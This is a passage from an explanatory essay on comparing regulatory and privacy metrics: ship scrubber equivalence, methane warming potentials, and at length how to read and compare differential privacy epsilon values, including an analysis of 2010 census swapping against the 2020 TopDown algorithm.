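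By 1991, better evidence showed that people wore automatic three-point belts without motors 64 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for ordinary belts in cars without automatic protection. Use reached 97 percent for motorized shoulder belts that nobody could disconnect, but only 29 percent of people in cars with motorized belts fastened the separate lap belt. These figures don't isolate the effect of the belt's design, because cars with different belts may have attracted different drivers and new state laws had raised belt use generally. Still, belts that met the same standard clearly differed in how much people used them.

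### Ship scrubbers

Since 2020, ships in most of the world have had to burn fuel with no more than 0.5 percent sulfur, down from 3.5 percent. Sulfur dioxide from ship exhaust damages people's lungs and causes acid rain. Regulation 4 of Annex VI to MARPOL, the international treaty on pollution from ships, lets governments accept another method if it is at least as effective "in terms of emissions reductions". Many shipowners chose scrubbers, which spray water through the exhaust to capture the sulfur, so their ships can keep burning cheaper high-sulfur oil.

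The International Maritime Organization's guidelines compare scrubbers with cleaner fuel by dividing the exhaust's sulfur dioxide (in parts per million) by its carbon dioxide (as a percentage). The carbon dioxide indicates how much fuel the engine has burned, so a shipowner can't improve the ratio by diluting the exhaust with air. Fuel with 0.5 percent sulfur gives a ratio of 21.7, while fuel with 3.5 percent gives about 152. A scrubber on a ship burning the 3.5 percent fuel must therefore remove about 86 percent of the sulfur dioxide to qualify.

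This is a sensible comparison for sulfur dioxide in the air. But the most common type of scrubber, the open-loop scrubber, pumps its used water back into the sea, along with acids, metals such as vanadium and nickel, and toxic hydrocarbons from the oil. A ship on low-sulfur fuel has no such discharge. The ratio counts the full reduction in air pollution without subtracting the harm displaced to the water.

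The guidelines limit the acidity and some of the hydrocarbons in the discharge, but not the metals. Defenders of scrubbers point out that seawater neutralizes the acid and already contains a lot of sulfate, and Japan told the maritime organization that it had modeled the risk and found it negligible. Opponents worry about busy ports and enclosed seas such as the Baltic, where metals and hydrocarbons can build up. Denmark, Sweden and Finland banned open-loop discharges in their territorial waters from July 2025. The countries in OSPAR, the convention that protects the northeast Atlantic, have agreed to ban them in ports and other internal waters from July 2027.

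These bans leave the equivalence under Regulation 4 in place, so a ship can still satisfy the air rule with a scrubber. Near the Danish coast, though, it has to switch to cleaner fuel or stop discharging the water. Similarly, chlorine dioxide can earn log credits from EPA for killing Cryptosporidium, but it leaves behind chlorite, which EPA limits separately. According to the Federal Register, that limit makes chlorine dioxide impractical for most plants that don't filter. A scale for one harm can therefore still be useful if separate rules limit the others.

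### Methane and carbon dioxide

Governments and companies usually add up greenhouse gases in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. They convert methane by multiplying its tonnage by its global warming potential, which is the heat that a tonne of methane traps over a chosen period divided by the heat that a tonne of carbon dioxide traps over the same period.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated in its 2021 assessment that a tonne of methane from fossil sources traps 82.5 times as much heat as a tonne of carbon dioxide over 20 years, and 29.8 times as much over 100 years. The two figures differ only because they cover different periods. Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide while it lasts, but its lifetime is only about 12 years, whereas some of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. After a few decades, the methane has done most of its warming,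 while the carbon dioxide keeps adding to its total.

Suppose a company can either stop a leak of 1,000 tonnes of methane or prevent 50,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. Over 100 years, the methane is equivalent to 29,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the company should prevent the carbon dioxide emissions. Over 20 years, it is equivalent to 82,500 tonnes, so the company should stop the leak instead.

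The fault in reporting emissions in "tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent" is that the unit does not show the chosen time horizon. The figure includes a judgment about how much to care about warming in the next two decades compared with later, although it looks like a physical measurement. Countries report under the Paris Agreement with 100-year values, while New York State's 2019 climate law uses 20-year values. The IPCC's 2013 assessment stated that there was no scientific argument for choosing 100 years over other periods. Someone worried about passing a dangerous temperature soon has a reason to prefer 20 years, while someone who cares most about the climate in 2200 has a reason to prefer more than 100.

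The time horizon matters only when someone trades one gas for another, because the same multiplier applies to any two projects that both reduce methane. More than 100 countries avoid the conversion in the Global Methane Pledge, which aims to cut the world's methane emissions by at least 30 percent between 2020 and 2030. Carbon dioxide savings don't count toward that target, so they can't offset a methane leak.

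## What an epsilon value measures and when two can be compared

Epsilon (ε) is the closest number privacy researchers have to a log credit. It is an upper limit on how much a published result can reveal about one person, whichever algorithm produced the result, and the epsilons of separate releases add up. Its weakness, like that of "tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent", is that it depends on choices that don't appear in the number.

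*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) dates a simple version of the idea to 1965. Suppose a survey asks whether people have evaded tax. Each person flips a coin in private. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A tax evader answers "yes" three times in four, and an honest taxpayer one time in four. Either answer is at most three times as likely from one kind of person as from the other. Epsilon is the natural logarithm of that ratio, so here it is ln 3, or about 1.1.

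Differential privacy extends this limit to any randomized algorithm. Two datasets are neighbors if they differ in one person's record. An algorithm M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbors D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

At ε = 0 the two probabilities are equal, so nobody's record affects the result, which makes it useless. A statistician publishing the number of people in a town who rent their homes can add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. The published count is then off by an average of 1 when ε is 1, and 10 when ε is 0.1.

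### From epsilon to a belief

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a probability p that a particular woman rents her home. By Bayes' rule, the published result changes the odds of this, p/(1 − p), by the ratio of two probabilities: that of the result if she rents, and that of the same result if she doesn't. Differential privacy keeps this ratio at or below e^ε. Converting the odds back into a probability gives the highest belief the attacker can reach:

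e^ε × p / (1 − p + e^ε × p)

| ε | Highest belief, starting from 1% | Highest belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.6% | over 99.99% |

Epsilon is an exponent, so small differences matter. At 1, the limit allows a guess about someone to become slightly better. At 5, it allows a guess that is probably right, and at 10 it rules out almost nothing.

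These figures are upper limits on the risk. An attacker reaches them only by knowing everything except the woman's answer and then seeing one of the most revealing results the algorithm can produce. Epsilon may also be higher than the algorithm's actual leakage because nobody has found a tighter proof. A high epsilon therefore means that the proof doesn't rule out a serious leak, while a successful attack shows that there is one.

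The meaning of an epsilon also depends on how many answers are possible. Cyffers considers a phone that reports the user's favorite emoji, chosen from 3,790, and sometimes replaces it with a random one. For the report to be true three times in four, as in the tax survey, epsilon has to be about 9.3. At that epsilon, the formula gives a ceiling of 75 percent if all the emoji were equally likely beforehand, but 99.99 percent for a yes-or-no question with even odds.

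The starting belief p must also be interpreted carefully, because differential privacy limits only what a family's own record adds to an attacker's knowledge. If a table shows that 90 percent of a street rents, an attacker who began at 50 percent will be about 90 percent sure that any given family there rents, however small epsilon is. The attacker would have learned nearly the same from the neighbors' answers alone. The right comparison is therefore between two beliefs the attacker could hold after publication, one with the family's real record in the data and one with a different record. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) calls this a "posterior-to-posterior" reading.

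### What delta allows

Many algorithms satisfy only a looser condition, which adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side:

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

Delta allows rare results that break the ε limit, and how bad those results are depends on the algorithm. For example, an algorithm might publish each person's full record with probability 1 in 100,000 and otherwise publish nothing. It satisfies the condition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Despite these low values, it would completely expose about ten people in a city of a million. Statisticians therefore often choose a δ smaller than one divided by the number of people. With other algorithms, the rare results exceed the limit only slightly, but you can't tell from ε and δ alone which kind of algorithm you have.

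### One person, one day or one click

The privacy unit is what the guarantee protects, and a smaller unit makes a given epsilon weaker. Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* includes Wikipedia's page-view statistics, which have an ε of 1 both for data from before February 2017 and for data from the next six years. The unit is 300 page views a day in the earlier data and 30 in the later data. For someone who read 300 pages in a day, the earlier guarantee covers the whole day at ε = 1. Under the later one, those views make up ten units, so the ε for the whole day could be as high as 10.

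Leaving out the unit can mislead even experts. A paper based on city travel data that Google shared with researchers reported an ε of 0.66 without explicitly stating the unit, so readers could have assumed that it covered everything about a user. It covered only whether a user had traveled between two particular areas in one week. The authors published a clarification after other researchers pointed this out.

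The period an epsilon covers matters because epsilons add up across releases, which researchers call composition. If one result can multiply the attacker's odds by up to e^ε₁ and a second by up to e^ε₂, the two together can multiply them by up to e^(ε₁+ε₂). Suppose one company publishes travel statistics every day for 30 days with ε = 1 per person per day, and a rival publishes its own for the same month with ε = 8 per person in total. A clinic visit on the 12th affects only one of the first company's daily releases, so an attacker who starts out 1 percent sure of the visit can reach at most 2.7 percent from that company's data, but 97 percent from the rival's. Where the person lives affects all 30 daily releases. For that secret the first company's total epsilon is 30, which allows practical certainty, so the rival has the stronger guarantee, although its limit is still 97 percent. Which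 company protects a person better therefore depends on the secret, and multiplying or dividing by 30 to put both epsilons on the same time period doesn't change that.

### Who counts as a neighbor, and who adds the noise

In some definitions, neighboring datasets differ by the addition or removal of one person, and in others by the replacement of one person's record. Replacing a record is the same as removing one and adding another, so an algorithm with an ε of 1 for adding or removing might have an ε of 2 for replacing. An evaluator who misses this could conclude that one of two identical algorithms is twice as private as the other. The 2020 census used replacement, which makes its ε values look worse next to most others. That choice was reasonable because everyone is supposed to be in a census, so people's answers are what need protecting.

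Where the noise is added also matters. With central noise, an organization collects the true data and adds noise to what it publishes. With local noise, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, so the organization never sees the true answer. Google uses a local system to discover new words that people type on its phone keyboard. According to Desfontaines, this system has an ε of 10 against whoever receives the individual reports, and an ε of 0.32 with a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ against an attacker who sees only the combined result.

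Both numbers are correct. Combining many people's reports also combines their noise, which hides each person better. Cyffers estimates that, with Gaussian noise, a local ε shared by n participants becomes a central ε of roughly ε/√n. A local ε of 10 may therefore be better than a central ε of 1 for people who don't trust the company. The Census Bureau already holds everyone's answers, so the central figure is the relevant one for its tables.

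### Identical noise with different epsilons

Many algorithms add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Analysts often describe the protection it gives with another number, ρ (rho), from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. If one person can change a statistic by at most Δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, then ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). For example, a count that one person can change by at most 1, with noise of standard deviation 1, has a ρ of 0.5.

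Gaussian noise has no finite epsilon unless δ is above zero. Far enough out in the tails, one bell curve becomes any number of times higher than its neighbor, so the ratio of probabilities has no limit. The analyst has to choose how much of the tails to set aside, and then converts with a standard formula:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

For ρ = 0.5, this formula gives an ε of 5.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and 7.3 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, although the noise is the same. The formula is also not exact. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) gives a tight value of 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Three analysts could therefore correctly report an ε of 4.4, 5.3 or 7.3 for the same release. If an attacker starts with 1 percent confidence in a guess, an ε of 4.4 limits their final confidence to 45 percent and an ε of 7.3 limits it to 94 percent, apart from the rare results that δ covers.

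Differences in δ can also reverse a ranking by ε. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, point out that Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

They describe Gaussian noise with μ (mu), which equals Δ/σ. Using μ changes the comparison between the two travel companies. Suppose the first company's daily ε of 1 comes from Gaussian noise and holds at δ = 10⁻⁵. By their conversion table, μ is then 0.27 a day. For repeated Gaussian releases the squares of μ add up, so the monthly μ is 0.27 × √30, or about 1.5. That corresponds to an ε of about 7 at the same δ, not 30. If the rival's 8 also holds at δ = 10⁻⁵, the first company now has the stronger guarantee for both the clinic visit and the home address. The evaluator can't tell this from "ε = 1 per day"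 without knowing which kind of noise produced it.

### Statistics published exactly

An invariant is a statistic published exactly as it is in the confidential data. If the number of renters on a block of eight households is invariant, someone who knows seven of the answers can work out the eighth by subtraction. No value of epsilon prevents this, because when there are invariants, the epsilon guarantee applies only between datasets with the same invariant values.

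More invariants can therefore produce a smaller epsilon. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which the invariants are so detailed that only one dataset fits them. The agency can then publish every record and still report ε = 0. In a less extreme case, a census-style swapping method with a 5 percent swap rate has an ε between about 12 and 19, depending on which counts it leaves unchanged, and ε is lower when it leaves more of them unchanged.

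### Five building blocks

*Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2025) organizes these choices into five building blocks. It counts more than 200 formulations of differential privacy and argues that the blocks are enough to describe most of them. The right-hand column applies the blocks to an invented table of a town's census answers.

| Building block | Question | Example |
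|---|---|---|
| Domain | Who is eligible for protection? | Everyone whose answers could be in the town's final census file |
| Multiverse | Where does the protection extend? | Only across files with the same total population |
| Input premetric | What is the granularity of protection? | One step is the replacement of one person's record |
| Output premetric | How does the analyst measure changes in the output? | The largest log ratio of probabilities, with δ = 0 |
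| Protection loss budget | How much protection is there? | ε = 1 |

A premetric is a measure of difference. Differential privacy requires the difference between two output distributions (measured by the output premetric) to be no more than ε times the difference between the two datasets (measured by the input premetric), for any two datasets in the same part of the multiverse. The privacy unit, the time period and the choice between adding and replacing are part of the input premetric, and delta and the variant are part of the output premetric.

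Bailie and colleagues compare an epsilon to the number on a banknote, which means nothing without the currency. The first four blocks correspond to the currency. Organizations can therefore lower an epsilon by changing those blocks, without adding any noise. For example, they can protect clicks instead of people, declare more statistics invariant, or shrink the domain. Some AI developers shrink the domain by training a model on a huge public collection of data, then on a smaller private one, and reporting an epsilon only for the second stage. Personal information in the first collection gets no protection, even if the same information is also in the second.

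An epsilon value is also meaningful only if nobody designed the algorithm by looking at the confidential data. An algorithm that always prints the same table has an epsilon of 0, since no record affects what it prints. But if its designer copied that table from the confidential file, the algorithm reveals confidential data despite its epsilon of 0.

When the first four blocks match, the release with the smaller epsilon has the stronger guarantee. An evaluator can also compare some releases whose blocks differ, if all the differences favor the same release. A guarantee of ε = 1 for a person's whole month is at least as strong as ε = 1 for each day, because a day is part of the month. Likewise, if two releases have the same epsilon but one has all the other's invariants plus extras, the release without the extras has a guarantee at least as strong. If one release has the more protective unit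 and the other has fewer invariants, the evaluator has to decide which matters more.

### Epsilons in use

The values in Desfontaines's list range from 0.1 to about 35, but so do the things they protect:

| Release | ε | What the guarantee protects |
|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia, one-off data on Russian editors | 0.1 | One editor's activity on one project in one country for a month |
| Microsoft, US broadband coverage | 0.2 | One user |
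| Google, pandemic mobility reports | 2.64 | One user's data for one day |
| Israel's health ministry, births in 2014 | 9.98 | One birth |
| Apple, new words typed on phones | 16 (local) | One user's data for one day |
| LinkedIn, audience statistics for marketers | 34.9 | One user's data, as one analyst can query it in a month |

The two figures don't show that Apple protects people better than LinkedIn. Apple's figure covers a single day, and Cyffers notes that after a few days the total exceeds what most experts would call a meaningful guarantee. But Apple adds its noise locally, so the company doesn't see the true data. LinkedIn's figure of 34.9 is the total for one analyst who uses up a monthly allowance of queries, each with an ε of 0.15, so two analysts who pooled their answers could learn more than that figure allows.

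A single ε may not cover everyone in the data. Facebook released statistics on the web links its users shared and viewed, with an overall ε of 1.69 for 96.6 percent of those users. The guarantee is weaker for the other 3.4 percent, presumably the most active. If a rule protects "any particular individual", an evaluator must also consider the weaker guarantee.

Other organizations publish too little for their epsilon values to be compared. LinkedIn has described one system's epsilon only as "in the hundreds", and Microsoft reports an epsilon of 4 for its suggested email replies without specifying the unit. *We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also finds that organizations often don't fully disclose their guarantees.

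### Registries, guidelines and a different number

In 2019 Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed a public "Epsilon Registry", where organizations would disclose their epsilons and the choices behind them. A version went online in September 2025. In *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) filled a prototype with 21 real uses of differential privacy and asked 16 practitioners to pick one that seemed particularly good and one that seemed particularly poor. The participants considered epsilon together with the privacy unit and the effect on accuracy, rather than ranking the systems by epsilon. They also asked whether each project helped society and needed differential privacy at all. They tended to prefer the systems with more disclosed details, which gives organizations a reason to disclose.

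But the participants were wary of drawing norms from so few examples and worried that popular but poor choices could become standard. They also expected organizations to hesitate, because an entry takes work and could attract regulators' attention. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed hosting the registry, and took comments on its draft plan (NIST, 2025) until December 2025. Even a complete registry would show only what others have chosen, and an ε of 10 could be unsafe even if most companies used it.

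NIST's draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) illustrates the basic rules for comparing guarantees. Two guarantees with the same ε are not directly comparable if their deltas or privacy units differ, but they can be compared if a formula converts one into the other. NIST describes the draft as a first step toward a standard that would prescribe settings and allow certification. The final guidelines, issued in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), help an evaluator ask for missing information, but an organization can still decline to provide it.

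Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting μ in place of ε and δ in their position paper for SaTML 2026, a conference on secure machine learning. When μ is 1, detecting whether someone is in the data is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a bell curve centered on 0 or the same curve centered on 1. An attacker who wrongly accuses 1 percent of the people absent from the data can correctly detect at most 9.2 percent of those who are present. If the attacker accepts 10 percent wrong accusations, the maximum is 39 percent.

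A single pair of ε and δ can give a much looser limit on an attack's success than an analysis of the actual noise. One image-recognition model has an ε of 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. That pair alone doesn't rule out an attack that detects over 99.9 percent of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 10 percent of the people who aren't in it. At the same rate of wrong accusations, the noise actually used limits detection to 61 percent.

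Gaussian reporting describes some algorithms poorly, including the coin-flip survey, and an algorithm that occasionally publishes a whole record has no finite μ. Converting older guarantees to μ also requires a judgment about which attackers matter. Kulynych and Honkela calculate that an ε of 1 with no δ corresponds to a μ of 0.40 if the attacker tolerates 1 percent wrong accusations, but 0.23 if the attacker tolerates only 1 in 100,000. They suggest dividing ε by 5 as a cautious general rule.

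Where μ fits badly, Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing the tightest guarantee available, such as the full trade-off curve, which gives the lowest possible rate of missed people for each rate of wrong accusations. If one algorithm's curve is above another's everywhere, it is more private against every attacker of this kind. If the curves cross, which algorithm is more private depends on whether the attacker needs to be nearly certain or will accept many wrong accusations to miss fewer people.

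Using μ solves the problem of differing deltas, but Gomez and colleagues go too far in describing it as comparable across any datasets and settings. A μ of 1 per click is still a weaker guarantee than a μ of 1 per person, and adding invariants lowers μ as easily as it lowers epsilon.

### Whether other methods are easier to interpret

People often complain that nobody knows what a given epsilon means or how to choose one. Cyffers attributes this to the difficulty of estimating privacy risk, which other methods only hide. Removing names from records seems easy to understand, but in the 1990 census a ZIP code, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87 percent of Americans. K-anonymity, which makes each record look the same as several others, also seems clear, but two such releases of the same data can together identify someone. On this view, people who propose an alternative should have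 to show that it works, and privacy researchers shouldn't have to break each one.

This is a good reply to anyone who rejects epsilon in favor of a rule such as "swap 5 percent of households" or "publish no group smaller than ten". Those rules are easier to picture, but they don't limit what an attacker can learn. The reply is less helpful to someone deciding whether two methods are equivalent. Cyffers recommends converting other variants into ε and δ for reporting, and considers the loss of precision minor because only the order of magnitude matters. That may be enough to spot a meaningless guarantee, but not for a close comparison, since ε values of 1 and 5 are the same order of magnitude yet allow an attacker's belief to reach 2.7 percent and 60 percent respectively.

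Cyffers also argues that any sound method should be expressible in terms of differential privacy, or its supporters should justify why it isn't. That translation is of little use for coarser tables, which the Commerce Department now prefers for official statistics. Suppose the Census Bureau publishes an exact count of renters for a county instead of noisy counts for its blocks. One person's answer changes the exact count with certainty, so the count's epsilon is infinite. If the Bureau declares the count invariant, its epsilon is zero. Neither value measures how much an attacker could learn from a count that covers 50,000 people, so comparing epsilons can't show whether the county table or the noisy block tables protect people better.

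## Swapping against added noise in the US census

Swapping and the TopDown Algorithm both change census data at random, so unlike coarser tables, they can have finite, nonzero epsilons. Bailie and colleagues calculated epsilons between 8 and 19 for swapping and an epsilon of 127 for the 2020 census, but the lower figures don't show that swapping protected people better.

The Census Bureau explains that the Commerce Department's June 2026 order bars both methods only for new products. The 2010 and 2020 tables remain public, and the Bureau must keep the answers behind them confidential for 72 years, so it still matters how well the two methods protect those answers.

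### How swapping worked in 2010

The Bureau kept secret the share of households it swapped for the 2010 census and some of its matching rules. Bailie and colleagues pieced together an outline of the method from the Bureau's publications.

A program first selected households at random, with a higher chance for unusual ones. The chance rose if a household included someone of a race found nowhere else on its block, and fell if the block was large. The program always selected households that were unique in their area on certain characteristics. It never selected a household whose entire record the Bureau had imputed (filled in because the real answers were missing).

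The program then looked for a partner for each selected household. The partner had to be in the same state but on a different block, with the same number of adults, the same number of children, and the same owner or renter status. If several households qualified, the program probably favored those that were also selected, lived nearby, or were themselves easy to identify, because the very similar system used in 2000 had those priorities.

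Finally, the program exchanged the two locations. Suppose a Samoan couple with two children rent a home on a block where everybody else is white. The program might swap their location with that of a white couple with two children who rent a few streets away. Each family keeps its ages, races and relationships in the data, but appears on the other's block. Every 2010 table came from the swapped file, so a reader who found a Samoan family on the second block couldn't be sure the family lived there.

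The program reportedly swapped only 2 to 4 percent of households. According to the Census Bureau's *Comparing Differential Privacy With Older Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2021), about 57 percent of people in 2010 were the only ones on their block with their combination of sex, age, race and Hispanic origin. Swapping therefore left most of these people's records on the correct block.

Dormitories, nursing homes and prisons, which the Bureau calls group quarters, were too sparse for the program to find matches, so the Bureau replaced some of their data with values that a statistical model predicted.

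### How TopDown worked in 2020

TopDown adds noise to statistics instead of moving households. It starts by counting people and households in many categories, such as the non-Hispanic Asian men of voting age on one block. It then adds to each count a random whole number drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. As a result, the count of children on a block might be minus two, and the counts for a county's blocks might not add up to the county's count.

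In its second step, the algorithm builds an artificial list of people and households whose totals are as close as possible to the noisy counts. The list can't contain impossible records, such as a mother younger than her children, and a few of its totals must match the confidential data exactly. The published tables are counts from this list, so they do add up.

The Bureau ran TopDown twice. The first run produced the redistricting file, which states use to draw electoral districts, and the second produced the more detailed Demographic and Housing Characteristics File. The results of the second run had to agree with those of the first. Other noise-adding algorithms produced three more specialized products.

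### What each method left exact

| Statistic | Household swapping | TopDown |
|---|---|---|
| Population of each state | Exact | Exact |
| Housing units on each block | Exact | Exact |
| Occupied homes on each block | Exact | Noisy |
| Adults and children on each block | Exact | Noisy |
| Number of Americans aged 25 to 34 | Exact | Noisy |
| Occupied group quarters on each block, by type | Not guaranteed | Exact |

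Swapping has more invariants than added noise because it only trades households that match on certain traits. Two families that trade places have the same number of adults and children, so each block's totals of adults and children stay the same. Both families also live in the same state, so no statewide household total changes, however detailed. If partners must both rent or both own, the number of rented homes on each block also stays exact. A table showing that all eight households on a block rent would then be true, and swapping would not hide that fact.

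Bailie and colleagues illustrate this with 1940 census records from Massachusetts. They moved half the households between counties, matching them on size. In Suffolk County, which contains Boston, the number of owner-occupied homes rose from 49,656 to 67,357. But the county's total number of homes (226,209) and the state's total number of owner-occupied homes (435,805) stayed the same.

*A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken (III)* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2025) points out that swapping's invariants are built into its design, while TopDown's came from the Constitution and from policy. The Constitution requires exact state populations. The Bureau considered making block populations exact too, but decided against it. No version of swapping, however, could keep only TopDown's three invariants, because exchanging locations also leaves the number of Americans aged 25 to 34 unchanged.

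### An epsilon for swapping

The actual 2010 method has no finite epsilon, even if the claim treats all its invariants as public. A finite epsilon limits how much more likely a result can be under one version of the data than under another, so any result possible under one version must be possible under the other. Swapping households in separate pairs breaks this condition. Suppose three matching families, A, B and C, live on blocks 1, 2 and 3. Swaps in separate pairs can't move A to block 2, B to block 3 and C to block 1. An attacker who sees that second arrangement in the published file can therefore rule out the first.

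Bailie and colleagues therefore analyze an idealized method, the Permutation Swapping Algorithm. It sorts households into matching groups, such as all two-person households in one state. Within each group, it selects each household with the same probability and shuffles the locations of the selected households so that none keeps its original location.

This method differs from the 2010 system, which targeted unusual households, often preferred nearby partners and exchanged locations in pairs. Parts of that system are still secret. The epsilons below therefore apply to a method that only resembles the one the Bureau used. Before it turned to differential privacy, the Bureau had been studying shuffles like these and found that they gave better accuracy and better protection than pairwise swaps.

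At ordinary swap rates, the idealized method has

ε = ln(b + 1) − ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the swap rate and b is the number of households in the largest matching group. To see where the two terms come from, suppose an attacker considers two versions of the true data, and the second could have produced the published file only if the program had moved one more household. That makes the second version less likely for two reasons. The odds of selecting the extra household are only p/(1 − p). A larger shuffle also has more possible outcomes, up to b + 1 times as many, so any particular outcome is less likely. The formula takes the logarithm of both effects and combines them.

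For example, suppose the Bureau had swapped the 2020 data between counties, matching households on state and size. The largest group would be California's 3,948,028 two-person households, and ln(3,948,029) is 15.19. At a swap rate of 5 percent, p/(1 − p) is 1/19 and its logarithm is −2.94, so ε is 15.19 + 2.94, or 18.13. At 50 percent, p/(1 − p) is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so ε is 15.19.

The full 2020 results include two smaller areas: the tract, which is roughly a neighborhood, and the block group, which is a cluster of blocks within a tract.

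| Households move between | Matched on | Largest group | ε at 5% | ε at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counties | State | 13,475,623 | 19.36 | 16.42 |
| Counties | State and household size | 3,948,028 | 18.13 | 15.19 |
| Tracts | County | 3,420,628 | 17.99 | 15.05 |
| Tracts | County and household size | 939,185 | 16.70 | 13.75 |
| Blocks | Block group | 6,204 | 11.68 | 8.73 |
| Blocks | Block group and household size | 4,549 | 11.37 | 8.42 |

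The estimated ε for the 2010 data is between 18.29 and 19, with a swap rate of 2 to 4 percent and matching on state and household size.

The swap rate has little effect on ε. Swapping ten times as many households lowers ε by only 2.94 in each row. ε rises again at extremely high rates, because if almost every household is swapped, a household's published location is good evidence that it doesn't live there. With a million households in the largest group, no swap rate can bring ε below 6.91.

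### Why publishing more lowers epsilon

The bottom row of the table has the lowest values of ε, but that version of swapping publishes the most exact information. It leaves unchanged every household characteristic in each block group, in any combination, and the number of households of each size on each block. The top row's version guarantees such detail only for whole states. An evaluator who judged by ε alone would conclude that the Bureau could improve privacy by publishing more exact statistics.

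But ε covers only what the release reveals beyond the invariants, and swapping can hide less as more statistics are kept exact. Suppose the Bureau matches households on block group and size, and a block group has only one seven-person household. The algorithm has no household to swap it with, so it publishes the record unchanged, on the correct block, without increasing ε.

Leaving even one invariant out of the claim makes ε infinite. Suppose the claim no longer treats the number of two-person households on each block as public. The guarantee then has to cover both a version of the data in which a block has four such households and one in which it has five. Swapping always publishes the true number, so a table showing four is impossible under the second version, and no finite ε can bound the ratio of the table's probabilities under the two versions.

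The same is true of TopDown if the claim leaves out, say, the state populations. Adjusting noisy numbers normally can't weaken a privacy guarantee, because the adjustment doesn't use the confidential data. But TopDown's second step uses that data to make some totals exact. Bailie and colleagues say their proof is the first to cover both steps, and it works only if the claim includes the invariants.

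### Several epsilons for one census

TopDown uses Gaussian noise, so the Bureau can measure the privacy loss of each release with ρ and add the values. In the redistricting file, ρ is 2.56 for the counts of people and 0.07 for the counts of households, for a total of 2.63. The Demographic and Housing Characteristics File adds 12.66, and the three specialized products add about 40. The standard formula converts these totals to values of ε, with δ set at 10⁻¹⁰.

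| What the figure covers | ρ | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Redistricting file | 2.63 | 18.19 |
| Both TopDown files | 15.29 | 52.83 |
| All main 2020 products | 55.37 | 126.78 |
| All main products, for a person whose record the Bureau copied once | at least 221.48 | at least 364.31 |

The Census Bureau published different epsilons for the redistricting file, 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units, which add up to 19.61. Adding epsilons is valid, but with Gaussian noise it overstates the total. The formula for converting ρ to epsilon contains a square root, so adding the ρ values before converting gives a smaller number. The standard formula gives 17.90 and 2.70 for the two parts, which add up to 20.60. The Bureau's figures are lower, presumably because it used a tighter conversion.

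The redistricting file, with the same noise, can therefore have an ε of 18.19, 19.61 or 20.60, depending on the conversion. The highest swapping figure, 19.36, falls between the first two, so the choice of conversion determines which method looks more private.

The last row of the table accounts for imputation, in which the Bureau may fill in a missing record by copying somebody else's. The guarantee covers one record at a time, but a person whose record is copied once appears in the file twice, so changing that person's answers can change a count by two instead of one. Since ρ is proportional to the square of that change, it quadruples from 55.37 to 221.48, and ε rises to 364.31. The true total is higher, because this one leaves out the Bureau's population projections and other releases that used the 2020 data.

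Swapping has the same problem. If the Bureau copies a household's record once, that household's ε doubles, for example from 19.36 to 38.72. The census law protects "any particular" individual, so an evaluator shouldn't use 126.78 for everyone when some people's records are in the file twice.

### Comparing 8 to 19 with 127

The swapping figures are even better than they look beside the 2020 total, partly because they cover every table the Bureau could make from the swapped file. Swapping randomizes the records once, before anyone counts them. The 2010 census produced more than 150 billion statistics, and under the idealized method none of them would have raised ε. In 2020, every product that needed fresh noise increased the total ε, though tables made from already protected files did not.

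Second, swapping's guarantee covers a whole household, a more protective privacy unit than the single person covered by the 126.78. TopDown can't offer a useful guarantee for households because the census file allows households of up to 99,999 people. A single household could therefore change a count by 99,999, which would make ε enormous.

Third, swapping satisfies pure differential privacy, which has no δ. The 2020 algorithms satisfy only concentrated differential privacy, and the ε of 126.78 comes with a δ of 10⁻¹⁰.

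Swapping's invariants are a serious disadvantage, though, and ε doesn't account for them. An evaluator can't rank the two guarantees, because some differences favor swapping and others favor TopDown. Even comparing only the invariants gives no clear ranking, because TopDown keeps group quarters exact and swapping may not. The evaluator could put both methods on the same terms by treating both lists of invariants as public, and both epsilons would still be valid. But the comparison would then leave out the block-level counts of adults and children, which swapping publishes exactly and TopDown protects.

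These epsilons are too high to rule out much. Even the lowest, 8.42, would let an attacker's confidence in a guess rise from 1 percent to 98 percent. The limit for swapping is weaker still, because when one household moves, another has to take its place, so two versions of the data with the same invariants always differ in at least two records. The limit on telling them apart is therefore twice ε, or 16.84, which would allow an attacker to be almost certain. An attacker may learn far less than these limits allow, but the proofs can't show that either method prevents serious leaks.

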